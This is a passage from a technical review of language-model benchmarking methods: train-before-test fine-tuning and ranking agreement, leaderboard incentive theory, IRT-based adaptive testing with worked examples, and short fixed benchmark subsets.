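Another experiment suggests that leaked answers were not the main cause. On HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions), testers usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no advantage when tested this way. When the team listed the options and asked for a choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in the usual format too, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice tests.

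### Train every model, then test it

Equal preparation removed one bias within each benchmark, but would it make different benchmarks agree? Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, from six families, on 24 benchmarks. For each model and each benchmark, their procedure, train-before-test, has four steps:

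1. Take the benchmark's own training set, capped at 50,000 examples, and keep up to 1,000 separate examples for validation.
2. Fine-tune the model for five epochs (passes through the training data). Do this separately at three learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model.
3. Choose the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that scores best on the validation examples.
4. Run that version on the test items, capped at 10,000.

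To save memory, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark, so a model's medical and mathematics scores come from different versions of it. For comparison, they also tested all 61 models as released, which they call direct evaluation.

### Agreement rose on 274 of 276 pairs

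The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which halves the share of model pairs that they order differently.

| Rankings compared | Mean τ, direct evaluation | Mean τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open and the other 23 benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Pairs within language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
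| Language understanding and question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Benchmarks and perplexity | 0.48 | 0.74 |

NQ-Open, a question-answering test, had the lowest agreement under direct evaluation. It is one of two benchmarks in the set on which models write an answer instead of choosing one. In a chart of its ranking, which smooths over differences within the margin of error, Qwen1.5-14B was 50th as released, one place below a GPT-2 model with about a fortieth as many parameters. After training, Qwen1.5-14B was 14th. The GPT-2 model is unlikely to have known more, so the first ranking probably reflected how well each model's answers fitted the expected form.

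The two pairs that agreed less both involved Social IQA. Its τ with MathQA fell from 0.74 to 0.67, and its τ with CommonsenseQA, another commonsense benchmark, fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

Before training, benchmarks in the same category often agreed only modestly. Afterwards they agreed more, but so did benchmarks in different categories. Language understanding benchmarks agreed with question-answering benchmarks (0.76) about as well as with each other (0.75). The rankings are therefore useful for choosing a generally strong model to adapt, but less so for finding the best model in one subject, because they do little to distinguish ability in one category from ability in another.

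Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025 and so too recent for any of the models to have seen. After training, perplexity rankings agreed much better with benchmark rankings, as the table shows. Among base models, even perplexity rankings from before any fine-tuning had an average τ of 0.78 with benchmark rankings from after fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues had expected this lower figure, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

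In a principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models, the first component explained 70% of the variance under direct evaluation and 86% after training. Within the Qwen family, that share rose from 74% to 93%. Models built with more computation scored higher on this component.

### Noise, selection and model size

Small test sets don't explain the improvement. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test items, the average τ rose from 0.51 to 0.80. When Zhang and colleagues treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, it rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

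The choice of benchmarks is a bigger concern. Zhang and colleagues began with 37 that had at least 1,000 training examples. They dropped seven that require written answers, because these took a lot of compute and were too hard for small models. They dropped five more because over 20% of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve after fine-tuning. The average of 0.76 therefore describes benchmarks on which fine-tuning works. They also removed Paws-EN, whose ranking under direct evaluation correlated negatively with nearly all the others, which they attributed to an odd prompt template. Removing it probably made the reported gain smaller, since Paws-EN would have lowered the average for direct evaluation.

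Model size matters more than either, because the panel is very broad, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis within bands of similar size, each with at least five models:

| Parameters (billions) | Mean τ, direct evaluation | Mean τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
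| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Training raised agreement in every size band, but benchmarks still agreed little on how to rank the larger models. A τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks put only 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. People choosing a model usually have a size in mind already, because size determines what hardware they need, so the figures for each size band are more informative for them than the overall τ of 0.76.

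Results within model families fit the same explanation. Train-before-test raised agreement from 0.25 to 0.88 among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but only from 0.25 to 0.30 among the Yi models, which all have 6 or 9 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Yi models are hard to order because they were all trained with similar amounts of computation. Train-before-test seems very good at recovering an order that depends on scale, but much less good at producing a stable order among models of similar scale.

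### A version that needs no training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training data, and different training data can give different results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. The choice of data may therefore matter in train-before-test, but this result doesn't show that rankings would change, since every model gets the same data.

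Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, the model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times without the answer key, and training rewards the most common answer. The tester then scores the model on those questions as usual.

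Wang and Heckel found that the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after every model was given the same preparation. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed closely both before and after. These are only two pairs of benchmarks, all in mathematics, so they are far weaker evidence about agreement across datasets than the 276 pairs in the supervised study.

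Wang and Heckel tested whether training on test questions without the answers gives models an unfair advantage on those questions. They trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves, and the scores were nearly the same. In one comparison on GSM8K, their method used 6.6 times as much compute as direct evaluation, while supervised fine-tuning used 32 times as much.

But rewarding the most common answer can fail badly. On a set of clinical cases, a model that skipped the first stage learned to give appendicitis as its diagnosis 99.93% of the time. Wang and Heckel also consider the method unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor sign that they are correct.

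They then applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, those versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. The scores came from separate papers, so some of that gap may come from differences in how each team ran its tests. After the same preparation, the gap almost vanished. One version, which had been trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead, so equal preparation doesn't erase every difference made by training.

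### Would developers stop preparing for the test?

If a benchmark's organisers train every model before testing it, a developer gains less from preparing in advance. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this mathematically, calling the procedure tune-before-test. Each model *i* has a quality θ*ᵢ*. The organisers give every model the same amount of training Δ, and each developer may add extra preparation *eᵢ* at a cost *c*(*eᵢ*). The model's score depends on θ*ᵢ* and on the total preparation Δ + *eᵢ*. A developer whose model finishes in place *r* receives a reward *Rᵣ*, so its payoff is

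*Rᵣ* − *c*(*eᵢ*).

The proof assumes that a better model scores higher whenever preparation is equal, and that preparation has diminishing returns. It also assumes that catching up doesn't get easier for a weaker model as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. They first show that in any equilibrium the models must rank by quality. The developer in last place would then stay last even with extra preparation, so it does none. The developer just above it can then stop too, because its better model will stay ahead without extra preparation. The same reasoning applies to each developer up to first place, so the only possible equilibrium is one in which no developer does extra preparation.

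That equilibrium exists only if overtaking the next model never pays. For every place *r* below the first, the condition is

*c*(effort needed to overtake) ≥ *Rᵣ*₋₁ − *Rᵣ*.

If the condition fails at even one place, there is no equilibrium, so some developer always has a reason to change what it is doing. The paper's abstract states without qualification that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem applies only where moving up a place is worth more to a developer than the effort it takes. That is plausible for a prestigious leaderboard with closely packed scores.

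When the organisers train every model first, a developer needs more extra training to overtake a competitor, because every model has already made the easy gains. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on WinoGrande. Without this preparation, a developer needed 18 extra training steps, of eight examples each, to change the ranking. After the organisers had trained every model for 3,000 steps, the developer needed at least 384,668. The second number is extrapolated from fitted curves and shouldn't be taken literally, but the difference is very large.

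The proof gives organisers a good reason to consider the procedure, but it provides much less evidence about whether rankings hold on other datasets. It assumes that equal preparation reveals the better model, and "better" can mean something different on each benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that θ could be a weighted mix of several abilities, with weights that depend on the benchmark. Two benchmarks could then both remove the incentive to prepare and still rank the same models differently.

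### Better measurement, or fewer real differences?

We can treat a model's score as the sum of its general ability, its preparation for that kind of test, its real skill at that particular task, and some noise. Scores on two benchmarks in different subjects mainly share the general ability component. The two rankings will therefore agree more if training evens out the models' preparation, but also if it evens out their real skill. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples could easily do both.

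If scores follow a joint normal distribution, the rise in τ from 0.52 to 0.76 corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.73 to about 0.93. By this rough estimate, training reduced the variance that benchmarks don't share by about 80%, relative to the variance they do share. We can't tell from the rise in agreement how much of the removed variance came from unequal preparation and how much from real differences in skill.

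Zhang and colleagues reran the direct evaluation with five solved examples in each prompt, which can show a model the format but can't teach it much of the skill. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.61, over a third of the gain from fine-tuning. For NQ-Open, it rose from 0.23 to 0.44. Format therefore probably explains a good part of the original disagreement. The rest is harder to explain, partly because the smallest models may not make good use of examples in a prompt.

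Zhang and colleagues argue that consistent rankings matter even if people can choose a benchmark close to their own application, because benchmarks for the same skill contradict each other under direct evaluation and no benchmark matches an application exactly. They add that people often adapt models before using them, so potential is the right thing to compare. They also argue that fine-tuning did not create the consistent order, since the perplexity of the base models already predicted it.

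The perplexity result is good evidence that the order reflects something already in the models. But perplexity on general text is a broad measure, so it can't show whether fine-tuning removed narrower strengths. For example, a developer may have trained a model to be good at medical questions. Even if fine-tuning lets every other model catch up, the original advantage was real for anyone who wanted to use the model without fine-tuning it.

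In a 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues described train-before-test as levelling the playing field and recommended it as a default part of benchmarking. In the 2026 version, they present it as a way to compare models' potential after adaptation, and keep direct evaluation for judging whether a model is ready to use. This more modest position is easier to defend. The results are directly relevant to a team that plans to fine-tune a model, although the low agreement among models of similar size limits how much they help. They are only indirect evidence for someone who will use a model as released, because both rankings in each comparison come from fine-tuned models. A high τ between those rankings doesn't show that a train-before-test ranking on one dataset predicts how the released models will rank on another.

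The method also requires permission to train the models, which many commercial developers don't easily give. Zhang and colleagues respond that the fault then lies with the developer. That may be fair, but a tester who can only send questions to a model and read its answers still can't use the method.

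## How does adaptive benchmarking score answers and choose questions?

Adaptive benchmarking needs only a model's answers, so testers can use it on commercial models they have no permission to train. The idea comes from computerised adaptive exams for people, in which a right answer tends to bring a harder question next and a wrong answer an easier one. The GRE and GMAT, two admissions tests for graduate study, have used this method. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* and called their version Fluid Benchmarking.

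Adaptive benchmarking gives different models different items and scores each model by its estimated ability instead of its share of right answers. Both changes depend on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that relate right and wrong answers to the test-taker's ability and the properties of each item.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Fluid Benchmarking uses the two-parameter logistic model. The chance *p* that a language model answers an item correctly is

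*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability. The item's difficulty *b* is on the same scale as θ, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination *a* is a positive number that sets how sharply this chance rises with ability around that point. If an item has *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have chances of 12%, 50% and 88%. If *a* is only 0.5, the chances are 38%, 50% and 62%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of high ability.

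This formula is close to the one Recht and colleagues used to illustrate how ImageNet rankings could hold while scores fell. Its main addition is *a*, which lets some items separate models better than others.

There are simpler and more complex versions. The Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds a floor *c*, because even a weak model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question:

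*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the three-parameter version in a method called ATLAS. They also tried the two-parameter version on the same five benchmarks, and neither version was better on all five.

### Learning the item values from earlier models

An adaptive test can begin only after calibration, which estimates *a* and *b* for every item. Calibration uses a table showing which items each earlier model answered correctly. Software then searches for the model abilities and the item difficulties and discriminations that best explain the whole table.

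An item gets a high difficulty if few models answered it correctly, and a high discrimination if those that did were mostly the models that did well on the other items. The calculation doesn't use the content of the items, so on a commonsense benchmark, θ measures whatever the items have in common across the calibration models, which may or may not be common sense.

The scale also has no natural zero, since adding the same number to every θ and every *b* doesn't change any model's chance of answering correctly. Researchers usually fix the scale by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 is then roughly one standard deviation above the average calibration model.

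Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks on the answers of 102 models from a public leaderboard. They left out fine-tuned and merged models, because clusters of near-copies could distort the item values, and they left out relatives of the six models they planned to test. Li and colleagues used between 3,467 and 4,680 models for each benchmark. They first removed items that over 95% of models answered correctly, and items on which success had little or no positive correlation with the total score.

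The larger number of models is less of an advantage than it looks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, note that most of the thousands of models on a later version of that leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models. But 102 models give only rough item values. Even the share of models that answer an item correctly has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

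Calibration also goes out of date. Items that no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will soon be given these items, which can't be ranked by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item values regularly. Li and colleagues measured the problem on ARC, a set of school science questions, by comparing each model's adaptive estimate with its estimate from all the items. The average difference was 0.084 when they set aside test models at random, and 0.126 when they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones.

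A new benchmark may have no earlier answers, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) identifies as a limitation of adaptive methods, particularly for safety tests. One workaround is to train a model to predict an item's difficulty from its content. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive tests that start from such predictions.

### Scoring a new model

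Once the item values are known, the software holds them fixed and estimates the new model's ability, θ. A right answer scores *u* = 1 and a wrong one scores *u* = 0. The probability of the observed answers at a given θ, called the likelihood, is the product of *p* for each right answer and 1 − *p* for each wrong one.

The likelihood alone gives no usable estimate for a model that has answered everything correctly, because a higher ability always fits better. Hofmann and colleagues therefore combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes which abilities are plausible before the test, and take the most probable ability given both. With a standard normal prior, that ability satisfies

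θ = Σ *a*(*u* − *p*),

where the sum runs over the items answered so far and each *p* depends on θ. Unexpected successes push the estimate up and unexpected failures push it down, in proportion to the item's discrimination. Li and colleagues instead take the average of all possible abilities, weighted by their probability, which is more stable when there are few answers.

Accuracy counts every right answer equally. To see how ability differs, move the terms that contain θ to the left:

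θ + Σ *ap* = Σ *au*.

The left side rises with θ. If two models answered the same items, it is also the same function for both, so the model with the larger Σ *au* gets the higher ability. The score therefore ranks models by the number of right answers, weighted by discrimination. Difficulty doesn't affect this ranking, so although IRT is often said to give more credit for hard questions, the two-parameter model does so on a shared set of items only if those questions also discriminate better.

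This appears to have happened in an example from Li and colleagues. Two models each answered 83.3% of the WinoGrande items correctly, but ATLAS estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on harder items, which were also more discriminating. Across whole benchmarks, however, accuracy and estimated ability mostly agree, with correlations of 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Between 23% and 31% of models moved more than ten places, but ten places is a small shift in rankings of more than 3,000 models.

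Difficulty does matter when models answer different items. Suppose two models each answer one item correctly, and both items have *a* = 1. If the first item has difficulty 0 and the second has difficulty 2, the models' ability estimates are 0.40 and 0.77. Accounting for difficulty puts models on one scale even though they took different tests. Accuracy can't do that in an adaptive test. An ideal adaptive test gives each model items it has about an even chance of answering correctly, so every model would score near 50%.

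### Choosing the most informative item

A question that a model will almost certainly get right, or almost certainly get wrong, reveals little about its ability. Fisher information measures how much an item adds to the precision of the estimate. In the two-parameter model it is

*I*(θ) = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*).

An item gives the most information, *a*²/4, when the model's ability θ equals the item's difficulty *b*. Doubling the discrimination *a* quadruples this peak but also makes it narrower. When ability and difficulty differ by 1, an item with *a* = 2 gives 0.42 units of information, while an item with *a* = 4 gives only 0.28.

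Information from separate items adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate, which shows its typical error, is approximately

SE = 1 / √(Σ *I*).

Fluid Benchmarking then repeats a short cycle:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Calculate the information that each unused item carries at that ability.
3. Give the model the item with the most information and mark its answer.
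4. Return to the first step, unless the test has reached its stopping point.

Methods differ in how they choose items. Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same item, because every model starts with the same estimate. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to medical questions, picks the first item at random. ATLAS starts with an item of difficulty close to 0, then picks each later item at random from the five most informative ones to avoid relying too heavily on one type.

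### A worked example

Take a bank of three items, a standard normal prior and a starting ability of 0.

| Item | *a* | *b* | Chance of a right answer at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 62% | 0.06 |

Item 1's difficulty exactly matches the model's estimated ability, but item 2 provides more information because its discrimination is twice as high. The software therefore selects item 2 first.

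If the answer is right, the estimate solves θ = 2(1 − *p*). The solution is θ = 1.0, where the chance *p* is 0.5 and both sides equal 1.0. If the answer is wrong, the estimate solves θ = −2*p*, which gives about −0.17. The wrong answer moves the estimate much less because a model of average ability would probably fail this item.

The software now recalculates the information for the two remaining items. After a right answer, the information is 0.20 for item 1 and 0.05 for item 3. After a wrong answer, it is 0.25 and 0.06. Item 1 comes next in both cases because the bank has so few items to choose from. Suppose the bank also contained a fourth item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.5. Its information would be 0.19 at the start, so item 2 would still come first, but it would then rise to 0.49 after a right answer or fall to 0.16 after a wrong one. A model that got item 2 right would get the fourth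 item next, while a model that got it wrong would get item 1.

With only the original three items, the estimates after two answers are:

| Item 2 | Item 1 | Accuracy | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 1.12 |
| Right | Wrong | 50% | 0.66 |
| Wrong | Right | 50% | 0.15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0% | −0.48 |

The two middle rows have the same accuracy, but the model that solved the more discriminating item gets the higher ability.

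### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to end the test after a fixed number of items. Hofmann and colleagues mostly do this, with limits from 10 to 500 items. A fixed limit makes the amount of evaluation predictable, but the test then measures some models more precisely than others.

The alternative is to stop when the standard error falls below a target. Reaching an error of 0.3 takes about 11 units of information, 0.2 takes 25, and 0.1 takes 100, so halving the error takes four times as much information. Hofmann and colleagues tried this on HellaSwag with versions saved during one model's training. They stopped once the standard error was smaller than the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. They needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

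ATLAS uses targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag and TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods), tests with the two looser targets averaged 30 items, so the minimum length rather than the target determined when they ended.

A small standard error also does not guarantee an accurate estimate, because the formula assumes that the IRT model is correct. If errors were normally distributed with a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute error would be about 0.08. When ATLAS used 0.1 as its target standard error on HellaSwag, its estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157. Some of the difference may have arisen because Li and colleagues used different estimation methods for the short and full tests.

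A tester who only wants a ranking can stop testing once the models' order is clear. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) tests several models together, tracks the uncertainty in their scores, and stops when the differences are statistically significant. This took 32% fewer items than a fixed-length adaptive test. The method also works with continuous scores, such as translation ratings, and not only with right-or-wrong answers.

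*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing items and deciding when to stop as separate problems, and many methods address only one of them. The paper also notes that an adaptive test with fewer items can still take longer to run, because the software must wait for each answer, or each batch of answers, before choosing the next items.

### If there is one ability, item choice affects only precision

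Suppose the two-parameter model is exactly right and language model A has a higher θ than language model B. A then has a higher chance than B of answering each item in the bank correctly, because *a* is positive and each item has the same *a* and *b* for both language models. A therefore has higher expected accuracy on any set of items that both answer, however those items are chosen.

In an adaptive test the two models answer different items, so the argument also relies on each model's estimated ability converging to its true ability. Chang and Ying (2009) proved in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* that this happens as the number of items grows. Their proof assumes that items are available at every difficulty, that the test always picks one matching the current estimate, and that discriminations stay between two fixed positive limits. If both estimates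 converge, A must eventually rank above B.

The upper limit on discrimination matters because very discriminating items can leave an estimate stuck at the wrong value. Chang and Ying construct a test in which the *k*th item has a discrimination of *k*³. If a model gets the early items wrong by bad luck, its estimate can fall far below its true ability. Even if the model then answers every later question correctly, those answers raise the estimate too little for it to recover. No real bank has discriminations that grow without limit, but the example supports Chang and Ying's advice to use less discriminating items first, while the estimate is still rough, and save the most discriminating for later. Fluid Benchmarking has no rule that orders questions this way.

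The likelihood remains correct under adaptive selection, even though a model's earlier answers determine which items it sees. Mislevy and Chang (1998) showed this in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* by including the way the test selects items in the notation. The next item depends on θ only through the answers already recorded, so selection adds nothing to the likelihood that varies with θ, and the same estimation formula works for adaptive and fixed tests.

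Item choice does change the amount of noise. In a hypothetical bank where every item has *a* = 2 and difficulties follow a standard normal distribution, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability provides 1 unit of information. An item picked at random provides 0.61 on average for a model with ability 0, but only 0.19 for a model with ability 2, because most of the items are too easy for that model. The table shows roughly how many items it takes to reach a standard error of 0.2, ignoring the prior.

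| Model's ability | Perfectly matched items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 41 |
| 2 | 25 | 132 |

In a real adaptive test, the ability isn't known in advance, so the test does somewhat worse than the matched column at first. But real items differ in discrimination, and picking the best ones may save more items. Truong and colleagues cite a reading test for people that reached a reliability of 0.9 with 75 adaptively chosen items, compared with 125 random ones.

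Less noise makes a ranking more likely to be right. If two models differ by 0.5 in ability and each estimate has a standard error of 0.4, the test ranks them correctly about 81% of the time. With a standard error of 0.2, this rises to about 96%. Adaptive selection can therefore raise agreement with another dataset even when all the assumptions hold. In the earlier formula for observed correlation, it raises the reliability of one test but does not change the true correlation. Random selection reaches the same ranking with more items, and the two methods give identical estimates once they have used the whole bank. In very short tests, the prior complicates this slightly because it pulls estimates more strongly towards the average when the items carry little information.

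In a long test that fits the IRT model perfectly, accuracy and estimated ability rank language models in the same order, so IRT scoring also helps only by reducing noise. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that IRT scoring raises validity while adaptive selection reduces variance. If either one changes how well a ranking holds on other datasets by more than the reduction in noise can explain, the IRT model's assumptions must be failing somewhere. Whether adaptive selection alters validity therefore depends on how far those assumptions fail.

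### The assumptions, and what happens with several abilities

The argument needs three assumptions. The first is that a single ability explains all the answers. The second, local independence, is that once we know a model's ability, its answer to one item doesn't help us predict its answer to another. Two questions about the same passage could easily violate this. The third is that each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every model. Psychologists call a violation of this differential item functioning, and Truong and colleagues expect it to be a particular problem for AI because models differ so much in design and training data.

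Some violations can be detected in the data. Rosenbaum (1984), in *Testing the Local Independence Assumption in Item Response Theory IRT*, derived a check that doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curves. If, among models with the same score on the rest of a test, those that get one item right are more likely to get another wrong, then a single ability with rising curves and local independence can't explain the answers. Li and colleagues instead measured how strongly pairs of items still correlate after removing the effect of ability. Only between 0.2% and 2.1% of pairs on their five benchmarks exceeded 0.20, a common warning level.

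Such checks can miss unequal preparation. Suppose a developer trains its model on similar questions, which lowers the difficulty of every item on a benchmark by the same amount for that model. The formula depends only on θ − *b*, so the model's answers look exactly like those of a model with higher ability. Neither IRT scoring nor adaptive selection can detect or correct for this advantage.

When there are several abilities, θ becomes a list of numbers, and each item has a matching list of weights, **k**, for how much it draws on each ability. In the version Krumdick and colleagues describe, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(**k**·**θ** − *b*))), where **k**·**θ** is the weighted sum of the abilities. Fisher information becomes a matrix, *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)**kk**ᵀ, because an answer can make the estimate of one ability more certain while revealing little about another. Their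 software picks the item expected to most reduce uncertainty in predictions across a chosen set of target tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance in their data from 65 models and 163 tasks, but they still used three abilities. Hofmann and colleagues found that using two to five abilities within each benchmark didn't consistently fit better than using one, so Fluid Benchmarking estimates a single ability for each benchmark.

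If a benchmark measures several abilities, there may be no single correct ranking of models. The ranking depends on the mix of questions, as in the earlier example of algebra and geometry, and in an adaptive test the selection rule partly determines that mix. Designers of human exams often limit this effect by requiring a set share of questions from each subject area, but Fluid Benchmarking chooses questions by information alone.

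## Do fixed short versions of a benchmark keep the ranking?

Adaptive selection is worth its extra complexity only if it does better than a fixed subset, a shortened benchmark where every model answers the same items. Fixed subsets are easier to use because a tester can run all the items at once and anyone can repeat the test exactly.

Shared items also cancel some of the noise in a comparison. Suppose two models answer the same *n* random items. Write *d* for the share of items that only one of them gets right, and Δ for the true difference in accuracy. The standard error of the measured difference is then

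√((*d* − Δ²)/*n*).

If two models both have an accuracy near 50% but differ on only 20% of items, testing them on the same 100 items gives a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points for the difference in their accuracy. Testing each model on its own 100 random items would give a standard error of about 7.1 points. An adaptive test gives models different items, so it loses this advantage and relies on its estimates of item difficulty to make up for it.

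### How the main methods choose and score items

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) divides the task into two steps, choosing the items and predicting the full score from the model's answers. The simplest method picks items at random and reports the model's accuracy on them. Most of the well-known alternatives date from 2024, and researchers still compare newer methods with them.

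Vivek and colleagues introduced anchor points, which are benchmark items chosen using the answers of calibration models. The method groups items that those models tend to answer alike, then keeps the most central item in each group. Each kept item counts in proportion to the size of its group. If three groups contain 50%, 30% and 20% of a benchmark and a model gets only the first and third anchor points right, its predicted score is 70%.

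tinyBenchmarks, by Maia Polo and colleagues, groups items by their IRT values instead of the raw answers. It then estimates a new model's ability from the chosen items and uses that to predict its chance of success on every item it skipped. The most accurate version averages this prediction with a score weighted by group size, as anchor points does.

metabench, by Kipnis and colleagues, shortens several benchmarks together. It divides the calibration models' abilities into bands and picks the item with the most Fisher information for each band. Fluid Benchmarking uses the same measure, but metabench fixes its items in advance to cover all levels instead of matching them to each model.

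A fourth approach keeps the harder items. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) kept only a tenth of the easy items, defined as those that seven leading open models all answered correctly with more than 80% confidence. It also dropped items that all seven got right from the answer options alone, which suggests that the models had seen the items in training or that the wording gives the answer away, and it removed half of each group of near-duplicates. The filtering cut ARC by 69%, MMLU by 43% and CommonsenseQA by 34%, yet the order of 29 models barely changed, with a τ between 0.95 and 0.98.

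The ranking stays stable largely because removing an item that every model answers correctly lowers every model's count by one, which can't change their order. But the seven models used to identify the easy items were all strong, and some of the removed items could still separate weaker models. Among 11 models ranked by ARC score, only the two weakest swapped places.

### Models with similar scores often change places

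A short version can have a high τ and still misorder many models with similar scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far apart two models' scores must be on the full benchmark before a short version ranks the better one first at least 80% of the time. It tested anchor points, tinyBenchmarks, random sampling and three other methods on hundreds of models.

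With ten items from MMLU, random sampling needed a gap of 20 points and tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5. With 500 items, both needed only 2. On MMLU and two other large benchmarks, random sampling was competitive with the specialised methods at about 250 items or more.

Anchor points did best with ten items but worst with 1,000. When Yauney and colleagues selected 1,000 anchors from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 47% of the anchors represented only themselves, while 10% of them represented half the benchmark.

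As with agreement between benchmarks, τ depends heavily on how widely the models' scores differ. Ten anchor points gave a τ of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.43 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. On both benchmarks, the anchor points could reliably separate models whose scores were about 6 points apart. The models' scores spanned 50 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 24 on GPQA, which probably accounts for most of the difference in τ.

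Short tests do worse on models of similar size. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no 25-item version could reliably rank pairs that close. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points.

### A random sample with a regression

If random items do so well, the scoring step may matter more than the choice of items. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They used a random 75% of the models for calibration and gave each method only 50 answers from each remaining model. They measured the average difference between the predicted and true scores on the full benchmark.

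Five of the methods already existed: plain random sampling, two versions of anchor points and two of tinyBenchmarks. The other six were new to this task. One draws 50 random items and fits a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its weights small, to predict a model's full score from its answers to those items. Another does this 10,000 times and keeps the sample that predicts best in cross-validation.

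The first column of results below comes from this experiment. For the second column, the team calibrated on the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%.

| Method, with 50 items | Average error, similar models (points) | Average error, stronger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain accuracy | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
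| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected estimator (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, adding the regression to a random sample reduced the error by 37% on average across benchmarks. The combined version of tinyBenchmarks, the best of the earlier methods, reduced it by 30%. Searching through 10,000 samples improved the regression only slightly, so most of the gain came from how the method used the answers.

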